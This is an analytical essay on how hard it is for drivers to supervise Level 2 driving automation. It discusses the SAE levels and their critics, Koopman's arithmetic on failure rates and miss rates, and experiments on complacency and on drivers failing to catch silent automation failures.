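A driver who is watching the road and recognises the danger at once can respond in 1.5 seconds and just stop in time. If the response takes three seconds, the result is a severe crash. A driver who takes more than 3.8 seconds to look up, work out what is happening and move a foot to the brake will hit the vehicle before braking. Steering round it might be quicker, but only if the driver knows whether the next lane is free.

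Bainbridge argued that operators can deal with a fault by hand if they can leave it alone for several minutes. For somewhat faster faults, they can gain time with responses practised until they need no thought. If a fault develops within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary "whatever the investment needed". If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, engineers should not build the process.

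Driving falls only partly into her last category. Most hazards are visible before they become unavoidable, and nearly every driver is well practised at braking. Attentive drivers can therefore gain time in the way she described, but inattentive drivers meet the same hazards without warning. Her rule is a strong argument for fitting automatic emergency braking to any Level 2 car. SAE classes emergency braking as Level 0, so a feature's level does not indicate whether the car also has emergency braking.

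### The dispute over levels

In these arguments, the difficulty of supervision depends on how often the automation fails, how much practice the person gets and how much time they have to respond. A scale that sorts systems by what the machine does leaves out all three factors. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether such scales are a sound way to think about automation.

Sheridan and William Verplank devised the original ten-level scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it acts unless the person stops it in time. Near the top, it does the job and reports only if someone asks, and at the highest level it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

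A single number fits BMW's Motorway Assistant poorly because its functions belong at different points on the 1978 scale. It changes lanes only after the driver approves with a look, which puts that function in the middle of the scale, but it keeps its lane without approval, which belongs much higher. A driver can use both functions within a few seconds, and both are Level 2 on SAE's scale.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a similar objection in 2012. A mission consists of many changing functions, some of them running at the same time, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently. Its task force recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the debate over levels. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, endorsed this advice and added seven objections:

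- Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as if they were equivalent.
- It is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale.
- What a machine can do on its own depends on the task and its context.
- Levels encourage people to see simultaneous activities as a sequence.
- They divide up duties but ignore how the partners support each other.
- They do not require technology to be usable and understandable.
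- They give designers too little guidance.

Some of these objections don't apply to J3016, which states that it offers no guidance to designers and at least records the context through its operational design domain. The objection about teamwork is more damaging. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels reinforce the idea that a machine can replace a person in one activity and leave everything else unchanged. SAE's definitions of Levels 1 and 2 can be read that way, since each transfers one more control task to the machine and leaves the driver's other duties the same.

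They also propose separating two qualities that the levels combine: *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to cope without help, and *self-directedness*, its freedom to act without outside control. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify. A motorway feature that a driver can switch on along a country road is an example, and its level would be the same on either road.

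In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted an issue to the question. David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the scales, wrote the main article, and other researchers replied. He acknowledged the criticisms but wanted to refine the levels by describing how people respond to each. According to the trade publication EE World, he used SAE's scale as an example and argued its Level 3 should involve the person more, particularly in monitoring and intervention.

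In the most hostile reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) objected that levels had failed to predict how people perform in complex work. The main evidence in favour was a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments, only four of which used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately, added their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, and found little sign of the predicted pattern. In their own study, the operators' awareness of the situation actually improved as automation increased.

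This is a problem for both SAE and its critics. If a higher degree of automation does not reliably reduce professionals' awareness, we cannot assume that it necessarily reduces drivers' awareness. The comparison is limited, though, because nuclear operators work in trained crews, and only one of the five studies reported how people performed after returning to manual control, the moment that matters most at Level 2. That study, of air traffic controllers, found no relationship either.

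Jamieson and Skraaning also reported that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation and then dropped them. Pilots combined autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in ways that did not form an ordered scale. Kaber had cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they were useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the SAE scale was a simplification its stakeholders had agreed on, and that it was not yet clear whether the scale would work better on the road than levels had in aviation.

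Others defended levels with qualifications. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that levels support a useful model of a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle, and that designers can simplify or elaborate this model as needed. According to Kaber's summary, Endsley also found levels useful, but made them one variable in a broader model that includes the interface and how people interact with the system. Sheridan was more sceptical. EE World quotes him as saying that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and that design would remain largely a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

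Endsley's position suits the driving scale best. A level can usefully record who is responsible for watching the road, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of how hard the watching is. John Lee, another contributor, wanted an even wider view. In his slides, he contrasts the levels perspective, which has one driver and one piece of automation, with a network that also contains other road users and other automated vehicles (Lee, 2019).

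### Norman's rival diagnosis

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published in a Royal Society journal in 1990), Norman agreed that operators of automated systems fall out of the loop, but he blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation.

Norman's main example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. The crew had no time to work out the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman suggests that if the first officer had been flying, he would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction, and the captain would have started looking for a reason. The captain would have been relying on someone else to fly in that case too, but the autopilot did not report the growing correction as a human colleague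 would.

Norman also describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach, and the first officer did not realise it because this captain rarely answered anyway. Norman takes this as evidence that silence, not automation, puts people out of the loop. The case shows that the problem can arise without automation, but not that better feedback would cure the inattention that automation encourages.

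Norman thought automation caused the most trouble at an "intermediate level of intelligence", where it can do the routine work but can neither handle every abnormality nor give useful feedback on what it is doing. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more so. Level 2 cars fit this description well, and they fit it better as they handle more of each trip without becoming able to handle all of it.

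For Level 2, his diagnosis implies that carmakers could make supervision easier without removing any automation. A car could show that it is steering harder than usual against a crosswind, or that it is having more trouble detecting the lane markings. This would help with problems that develop gradually, but it would do less for the stopped lorry that the car has not detected, because the car would have no sign of a problem to display. A screen showing every detected vehicle would let the driver spot the omission, but only by comparing the screen with the road, which is another monitoring task.

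Norman acknowledged that good feedback is hard to provide. The 747's autopilot had been turning the control wheel all along, in front of the crew. In an informal simulator test of a similar case, a fuel leak, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the accident report. Too many alarms annoy people, and Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a machine as informative as a good colleague.

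Norman disagreed with Bainbridge less than it first appears. She had also warned that automatic control can camouflage a developing fault, and she wanted automation to "fail obviously". By 2014 he was stressing complacency and the limits of human monitoring, much as she had. He preferred that drivers keep making high-level decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the car handled the precise steering and braking. Having the driver confirm a lane change is a small step in that direction, though it keeps the driver involved only when the car is about to change lanes.

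### What theory cannot settle

Bainbridge, Endsley and Norman all give reasons to expect the miss rate, the share of failures that drivers do not correct in time, to rise as automation improves. That does not establish that better automation makes driving more dangerous, because it also fails less often. The number of uncorrected failures is the total number of failures multiplied by the miss rate.

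Suppose that a feature makes ten dangerous errors per 100,000 kilometres and drivers miss 1% of them, leaving 0.1 uncorrected errors over that distance. An improved version makes only one such error. If drivers now miss 5%, the figure falls to 0.05, and the car is safer despite the extra complacency. If they miss 20%, it rises to 0.2, and the improved version is twice as dangerous as the old one. The two versions are equally dangerous if drivers miss 10% of the improved version's errors.

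These numbers are invented, and the theory cannot provide real ones. Norman expected automation to make accidents fewer but more serious. Whether this holds for Level 2 depends on how often the systems fail on real roads and how quickly ordinary drivers respond.

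## The range of systems that share the Level 2 label

The Level 2 label covers systems designed to do very different things, and how often a system fails depends partly on what it is designed to do. Koopman notes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that even a car that drove from coast to coast without an intervention could be Level 2 if its maker still expected a driver to supervise. He objects that supervising a nearly driverless car is a different job from supervising a lane-centring feature.

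In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2024) proposes that the informal label "Level 2+" officially mean a Level 2 feature that can also change roads at an intersection or interchange. A car that only follows one road, changing lanes where necessary, would stay at plain Level 2. He accepts that other people might choose different criteria, and defends his own as simple and fairly unambiguous.

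### Two current systems

Toyota's Lane Tracing Assist is a simple Level 2 system. According to Toyota's (2026) overview of version 4.0 of its driver-assistance package, it keeps the car in the centre of its lane and works only while adaptive cruise control is on. In the owner's manual for version 3.0, *Lane Tracing Assist (LTA)*, Toyota tells drivers to use the feature only on highways and expressways. Where the lane lines are hard to see, the car follows the path of the vehicles around it.

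Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2, as InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* explains. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, in Tesla's Model S manual, describes a car that can pull out of a parking space, attempt the whole drive to a destination and park there.

| | Toyota, lane centring with cruise control | Tesla, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Highways and expressways | Most roads, including city streets |
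| Lane changes | Driver | Car, without asking for confirmation |
| Junctions and roundabouts | Driver | Car |
| Stop signs | Car displays the sign, driver stops | Car stops |
| Driver's hands | Firmly on the wheel | Free but unoccupied, where the car allows hands-free use |
| Main check on attention | Steering-wheel sensing | Cabin camera |

A Toyota driver has to brake at every stop sign, while a Tesla driver usually doesn't. But Tesla warns that "in rare cases" the car may not slow down or stop properly for a sign or traffic light, and it doesn't give a figure for "rare". It also tells drivers never to assume they can predict where the car will stop.

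### The stop-sign example

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman uses stop signs to explain why rare failures are harder for drivers to catch. If a feature stops at only half of the signs, its driver won't trust it and will either be ready to brake at every sign or switch the feature off. If it has stopped at 999 signs in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that any driver would be ready to brake when the car fails to stop at the thousandth.

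A driver who passes ten stop signs a day would take about a hundred days to see 999 successful stops. Those stops rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, even though they feel like overwhelming evidence. At ten signs a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would still mean about eleven failures a year.

Whether the reliable feature is more dangerous depends on how many of its failures drivers miss. If drivers of the unreliable version, which fails at half the signs, miss 1 in 1,000 of its failures, the car runs one sign in 2,000. The reliable version, which fails at one sign in 1,000, then runs more signs only if drivers miss more than half of its failures. Koopman's account implies that they would, but this is a prediction about how people behave, and the example doesn't prove it.

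Koopman also expects drivers to learn which parts of a system to trust. After a car has handled 50 or 100 red lights correctly, its driver stops worrying about lights. If the same car makes mistakes at stop signs or where an exit ramp splits off, the driver learns to watch for those. A driver can therefore have a low miss rate for one kind of failure and a high one for another on the same trip.

### Failure rates and miss rates

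If every failure the driver misses causes a crash, the crash rate is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the driver misses. The table shows how reliably the driver must catch failures to keep crashes down to one in 500,000 miles, which is fifty years of driving at 10,000 miles a year. All the figures are illustrative.

| The car fails once every | Failures the driver meets | Share the driver may miss |
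|---|---|---|
| 50 miles | 200 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500 miles | 20 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5,000 miles | 2 a year | 1 in 100 |
| 50,000 miles | 1 in five years | 1 in 10 |

A driver whose car fails every 50 miles has to catch almost every failure, but gets to practise about four times a week. If the car fails every 5,000 miles, the driver can miss a hundred times as large a share of failures without missing more per mile, but may go six months without a failure and then have a second or two to deal with one.

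A more reliable version has fewer crashes only if the miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls. The next table uses invented miss rates to show what can happen otherwise.

| The car fails once every | Share the driver misses | One crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 50 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 miles |
| 500 miles | 1 in 200 | 100,000 miles |
| 5,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 50,000 miles |
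| 50,000 miles | 1 in 3 | 150,000 miles |
| 500,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 1,000,000 miles |

Between the second and third rows, failures become ten times rarer but drivers become twenty times as likely to miss them, so crashes double. The car in the fourth row fails a thousand times less often than the car in the first row but still crashes more often. The automation is reliable enough to make up for the driver's inattention only in the last row. With other miss rates, the danger in the middle rows would shrink or disappear.

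In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) analyze test cars with safety drivers. They argue that people's ability to supervise varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so assuring safety can become harder as the automation matures. They maintain that the supervisor must be alert and respond well, and that the pattern of failures must also be one a person can supervise. They suggest that a similar analysis could apply to highly capable production cars, whose drivers are ordinary customers rather than professional testers.

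The arithmetic leaves out a good deal. For example, a car that runs a stop sign on an empty road doesn't crash, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. But even this simple version requires two numbers that a level doesn't provide. SAE assigns levels by design intent, so the cars in all five rows could be Level 2.

### Limitations and misbehaviours

The kind of failure also matters. Koopman divides failures into limitations and misbehaviours. A *limitation* is a predictable, evident boundary that the driver understands and can comfortably handle. If a car isn't designed to detect traffic lights, its driver knows to watch for them. A *misbehaviour* is an action that an ordinary driver can't reasonably correct, such as a sudden swerve, a surge of acceleration or abrupt braking. Koopman counts misbehaviours as design defects and doesn't think the driver should be blamed for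 them.

Some limits are hard to classify because drivers can't tell when they have reached them. A system might recognise traffic lights that are stacked vertically but not ones in a horizontal row, and few drivers would think to check for that. A rule that lane markings must be visible doesn't help a driver decide how worn is too worn. Koopman wants the car to enforce such limits. He also says that a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows they always have to stop it themselves.

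Toyota's system checks that the lane is roughly 10 to 13 feet wide, but its list of operating conditions doesn't include road type, so the driver apparently has to enforce the rule about highways. Toyota also warns that the car may follow the vehicle ahead out of the lane. This behavior is closer to a limitation in Koopman's sense, since a driver who knows about it can watch for it.

Tesla's warnings go further. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, in the Model Y manual, lists situations that may require the driver to intervene, including construction zones, debris, multi-lane turns and encounters with pedestrians. It adds that the list covers only a fraction of the possibilities, and that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward".

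A sudden swerve is a misbehaviour by Koopman's test, even though Tesla lists it under limitations. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it swerves with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the line in 0.9 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car will already be almost 1.5 metres into the next lane. A driver already holding the wheel might feel the movement and react sooner than one driving hands-free.

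In 2022, Koopman argued that a car that suddenly swerves into oncoming traffic is a malfunctioning prototype that only trained test drivers should operate, whatever level its maker claims. Tesla's warning doesn't show that such swerves are common or violent, and companies have legal reasons to word their warnings broadly. But Tesla is still asking ordinary owners to be ready for a failure that they know is possible but can't see coming.

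### Whether the same duty is equally difficult

SAE defends grouping these systems together on the grounds that the driver's duty is the same throughout Level 2. In clause 8.3 of J3016, SAE International argues that fractional levels would make the scheme ambiguous by removing the strict division of roles between person and system. Wendling made the same point to Brooke and Visnic, saying that drivers still have to pay attention in cars that do the whole driving task except when they fail.

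SAE has a better answer in its section on operational design domains. It accepts that each level may include a wide range of features, and says that describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurately requires both its level and its operational design domain, a combination it calls a *usage specification*. Toyota's would be roughly "Level 2, highways and expressways" and Tesla's "Level 2, most roads", which separates the two systems. A usage specification wouldn't separate a city-street system that fails every 50 miles from one that fails every 5,000.

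Drivers of these systems share the same duty to supervise, but the work it involves differs. A Toyota driver still handles every junction, stop sign and lane change, so supervising alternates with ordinary driving. On the motorway, they mainly have to check the car's position in its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. A Tesla driver may have no routine driving left to do, and has to supervise the system's decisions as well as the car's movements.

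In countries that drive on the right, a left turn across oncoming traffic shows the difference. A driver turning manually waits for a gap and then accelerates. A supervisor may not know whether the car has detected an oncoming vehicle until the car starts to move, and by then has to stop it as it enters the other lane. Koopman warns that if the car has made the turn correctly 100 times, the supervisor may well be unprepared to intervene on the 101st.

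Tesla shows detected vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on the instrument cluster, but warns that the display may leave out things the system takes into account. The car may therefore have detected a cyclist who doesn't appear on the screen.

The Tesla driver gets more help in some respects. Toyota's steering-wheel check can't detect where a driver is looking, whereas Tesla uses a cabin camera. Tesla also requires drivers to watch a tutorial and pass a short quiz before they use the system. If a driver ignores several warnings, the system switches off for the rest of the trip, and after five such "strikeouts" its use is suspended for a week. These measures may offset some of the extra difficulty, but J3016 doesn't require any of them.

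### The Level 2 loophole

The breadth of the label also affects which laws apply. Many US state laws on autonomous vehicles cover only Levels 3, 4 and 5, according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. A company with a nearly driverless car can avoid these laws by putting a person in the driver's seat and calling the car Level 2. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole", a phrase he has used since at least 2021, when it appeared in his blog post *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers*. There he proposed conventional regulation for features that resemble cruise control and said test platforms should have to follow J3018, SAE's standard for road testing.

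SAE classes a Level 4 prototype as Level 4 even when a human supervises it, so it doesn't approve of labeling one Level 2. But only the maker knows what it intends, and from the outside such a prototype looks much like a Level 2 car with an attentive owner. If a company sincerely plans to keep a driver in charge permanently, the Level 2 label is correct however capable the car is. Companies have a clear incentive to choose that label, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had chosen it for that reason.

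The loophole could extend to cars with nobody inside. Koopman describes a robotaxi without driving controls whose maker claims Level 2 because a remote supervisor is watching it, and perhaps nine other cars. SAE International allows for a remote driver at Levels 1 and 2. One person could hardly take over any of ten cars immediately and at all times, as the Level 2 duties require, but under SAE's rules this shortcoming wouldn't automatically change the cars' level. Koopman would regulate as an autonomous vehicle any vehicle with a remote connection that permits control over its motion, whatever its maker calls it.

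For cars with a driver inside, Koopman wants legislators to put any feature that turns at junctions in the same category as Level 3. This rule shares a weakness with J3016, because it sorts cars by what they do and not by how often they fail. A motorway feature that fails once in 50,000 miles would stay in the less regulated category, even though its driver might be badly out of practice. The rule's advantage is that a regulator can easily check whether a car turns at junctions, whereas finding out how many failures drivers miss requires experiments.

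## Experiments on catching rare automation failures

During the Second World War, psychologists began measuring how often people miss rare signals. British airmen on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines and missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter.

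### Mackworth's clock

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test that Mackworth devised and published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, so only 1% of its movements called for a response. Participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour spells separated by a half-hour break.

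Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. The National Academies chapter puts the initial drop at about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In one version, participants were also waiting for a telephone message. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. In another, Mackworth told participants to expect more signals whenever a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, but this made no difference. In a short history of the field, Noyes adds that shorter working periods and feedback helped.

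Later researchers asked whether tired watchers stop seeing signals or stop reporting them. They distinguished *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a signal from everything else, and *criterion*, the amount of evidence a person wants before responding. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that sensitivity often stays steady during a watch while the criterion rises, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. A driver whose criterion has risen might notice the car behaving oddly but wait a moment longer before acting.

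Adams and his associates got a different result with busier displays, which are more like a road. People watching displays with 6 to 36 possible sources of signals showed little or no decline in performance over several hours, although they missed some signals throughout.

### Checking a machine that does the checking

Unlike Mackworth's participants, the 24 adults in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had automation to rely on. They used a simple flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges and corrected faults. The software missed some faults, which the participants had to catch. The experimenters told them in advance that the software was not completely reliable.

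Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters switched the software off for the last two.

The two groups performed about equally well in the first block. From the second block onwards, people with constant automation caught significantly fewer of the faults that the automation missed. Those with varying automation were catching more than 80% of them after the fourth block. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

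The result supports the idea of automation complacency, but it does not fit the simplest version of Bainbridge's argument, in which people check less as automation gets better. Among people whose software had constant reliability, those whose software caught 87.5% of faults did no worse than those whose software caught 56.25%. At least in that range, performance depended on whether reliability stayed constant rather than on how high it was. Parasuraman and his co-authors suspected that complacency would also limit performance at 99% reliability or more, but they did not test this.

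The group's journal article, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports two experiments with 40 people. The gap in fault detection between automation of constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, and people then caught faults very efficiently. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended partly on how people divided their limited attention. A Level 2 driver officially has only the driving to attend to, but a phone or a conversation can easily become a competing task.

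Even the better software left two faults per block for a person to find, far more than a driver would tolerate. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman studied the harder case of a single failure. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) cite that work in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* as evidence of a *first-failure effect*, in which people respond very poorly the first time automation fails after a perfect run.

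### The meta-analysis and its critics

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues drew on studies from process control, supervisory control and aviation. It found that as automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved, but people were less aware of what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Every Level 2 feature is past that point, since it steers and brakes without waiting for the driver's approval.

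Jamieson and Skraaning's objection that the pattern hardly appears among professionals is weaker for cars than for power stations. Nobody selects Level 2 drivers to supervise automation and few have trained for it, so they are more like the students in most of the experiments than like licensed nuclear operators. However, most have driven for years, while a student in a laboratory may have learned the task the same day.

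The meta-analysis also compares systems by how much they do, whereas Koopman's argument about Level 2 concerns how often they fail. So the meta-analysis is better evidence about the step from Level 1 to Level 2 than about differences among Level 2 systems.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Victor and colleagues tested supervision in a real car on a test track. All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, but none worked on developing automation. Each sat in a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h, using experimental software that performed almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around either a dummy car or a full rubbish bag in the lane.

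The car in front swerved about three seconds before impact. Drivers could also have seen the object earlier, in a curve about 14 seconds away, before the car in front hid it again. At 70 km/h, a car travels 58 metres in three seconds and needs about 27 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who waited for the swerve had roughly 1.6 seconds to start braking, or could steer into the empty lane alongside.

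In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise, with no reminders, and the car braked for the object by itself. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the car reached the object.

The second and third experiments added countermeasures, and this time the car neither braked nor warned the driver of the hazard. In the second, drivers read a two-page manual on their responsibilities and were warned if they looked away for too long. In the third, drivers had half an hour of classroom training, usually some days beforehand. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and they watched videos of situations in which they would have to take over. Half of them also received reminders to hold the wheel.

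| Group | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes | 5 (31%) |
| Third experiment | 30 | Classroom training | Eyes | 7 (23%) |
| Third experiment | 30 | Classroom training | Eyes and hands | 9 (30%) |
| Total | 76 | | | 21 (28%) |

The reminders made drivers watch the road more, as intended. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the object, drivers in the second and third experiments spent 93% of the time looking at the road ahead, compared with 76% in the first. But crash rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups, and seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on group had been holding the wheel.

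The drivers who crashed had trusted the car more. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust at 6.2 on average, while the others rated theirs at 3.8. Most of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this".

A driver can therefore watch the road without expecting to act. A passenger in the front seat may see an obstacle as early as the driver does and make no move, because braking is the driver's job. A supervising driver has to see the obstacle and also conclude that the car will not deal with it. The only sign may be that the car has not yet slowed down, and a driver who waits to make sure can easily use up 1.6 seconds. These drivers had learned in the classroom that the car would ignore an object in the road, but some came to expect the opposite after half an hour of faultless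 driving in which it braked every time the car in front did.

This is a problem for Koopman's remedy of effective driver monitoring, at least if that means a camera. Inagaki worried about drivers whose minds wander, but some of Victor's drivers were looking at the obstacle and thinking about it, and wrongly predicted what the car would do.

The paper's summary that the 21 drivers crashed with their eyes on the object needs some qualification. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Looking at the road still helped, though it was not enough. No group drove by hand, so we don't know how many people would have hit the bag without automation. Two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene, and some comments suggested that drivers thought hitting a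 target in a controlled test was probably not dangerous.

The 28% figure is one of the few direct measurements of a miss rate for supervised driving in a real car. With 76 drivers, it is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 39%. If drivers of a less reliable car missed only 1% of its errors, a car that made a tenth as many errors would still have more missed errors at a 28% miss rate. But Victor and colleagues did not test a less reliable car, so it is unclear how much of the 28% was due to good automation and how much to a difficult event.

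### The cost of not steering

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) does include a comparison with manual driving. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, sometimes by hand and sometimes supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. The researchers told them that the system could not detect hazards. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it, and in half of these events the pedestrian or car then entered the driver's path.

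For nearly every event, drivers first looked at the hazard equally early in both modes. But they reacted later when supervising. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering, measured from the moment the hazard became real. A negative number means the driver acted before that moment.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
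| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car covers 13 metres in a second. Manual drivers tended to ease off when a pedestrian looked likely to step out, while supervisors more often waited to see. Misplaced trust is not a good explanation, because the participants knew the car would do nothing. Some of the delay may have come from the instructions, though, because Lee and colleagues asked people to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking switched it off.

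Hazards were so frequent in this experiment that it was a poor test of vigilance. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study of vigilance by Greenlee and co-workers, in which people pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Supervisors and manual drivers did about equally well overall, but the supervisors' performance fell more steeply as the drive went on, and they became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones.

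### Camera monitoring and announced limits

If half an hour of good performance can undo classroom training, several days of it might have a larger effect. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people make the same simulated 25-minute commute five times, with a day or two between drives. The hands-off system handled traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs. Cameras tracked the driver's eyes and triggered a warning after five seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. These thresholds follow current European rules and ratings.

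Near the end of the fifth drive, the car did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign and, without any warning, kept going towards a construction barrier about 50 metres beyond it. At 30 km/h, drivers had nearly six seconds from the sign to the barrier. Of the 22 people whose system had worked faultlessly until then, 19 did nothing until they had passed the sign. Eight let the time to collision fall below 1.5 seconds, and two people hit the barrier.

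The 9% miss rate is lower than on the Volvo track, but these drivers had about twice as long to respond. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that a state-of-the-art monitoring system may not be enough to keep such cars safe in cities. The system's thresholds help explain why, since a single glance just short of five seconds triggers no warning but would use up most of the time available before the barrier. But the study had no group without cameras, and drivers might have done considerably worse without them.

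The other 23 participants had a system that could not handle every situation. Five times per drive, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain, it signaled the driver to take over and switched off four seconds later. Nkusi and colleagues report that encountering these limits improved how drivers intervened and helped them keep monitoring. This agrees with Parasuraman's finding that people check automation better when its performance varies. It also suggests that a carmaker could keep drivers alert by having the car hand over control more often than it needs to, which would be an uncomfortable design choice.

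The researchers ran the two groups months apart and did not assign people to them at random, which weakens the comparison. The group with limits reported less trust, but it had already reported less before the first drive, and the handovers on the road cannot have caused that earlier difference.

In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study of Level 3 automation, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that drivers' trust dropped after a failure but then recovered fully, and that drivers stopped their extra monitoring as soon as the failure ended. People using Level 3 are allowed to stop watching, so drivers may stay cautious for longer at Level 2. But on the Volvo track, six of the 16 drivers in the second experiment did nothing when the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and five hit the bag 15 minutes later.

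Training seems to work better when drivers can anticipate the failure. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise situations in which automation would predictably fail. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner at these failures than at unpredictable ones. The result fits Koopman's distinction between limitations and misbehaviours, and implies that better training will do little to help drivers catch sudden swerves.

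### Shared steering and other ways to help

The evidence on whether drivers should hold the wheel is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and co-workers in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it. On the Volvo track, hands-on reminders made no measurable difference. Both results could be right, because holding the wheel can shorten the driver's movement, but the driver must still decide to act.

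Shared steering requires the driver to do more than hold the wheel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs in a simulator with 24 people. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation continuously apply force to the same steering wheel, and each can sense the other's input. In *traded control*, the automation steers alone until the driver applies enough force to take over completely. On every automated drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision.

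With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist and needed less force on the wheel. The margin is more convincing evidence than the reaction time, because the researchers defined the start of a reaction differently for the two designs. They found no difference in how smoothly the car moved or how strongly the driver and automation steered against each other. Drivers felt more in control on drives where they reacted more slowly, so their sense of control may be a poor guide to safety.

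The study does not test whether shared steering reduces complacency, because the participants knew that the car might cause collisions, and it tried to do so about once every two minutes. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. Shared steering could still plausibly address what went wrong on the Volvo track, because a driver who is always helping to steer has less reason to assume that the car will act alone.

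Another approach is to show drivers what the car is about to do. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers after silent failures. A projected path running straight through a rubbish bag would show drivers that the car was not going to avoid it, which Victor's drivers misjudged. The same paper notes that very few researchers have tested ways to help drivers with silent failures.

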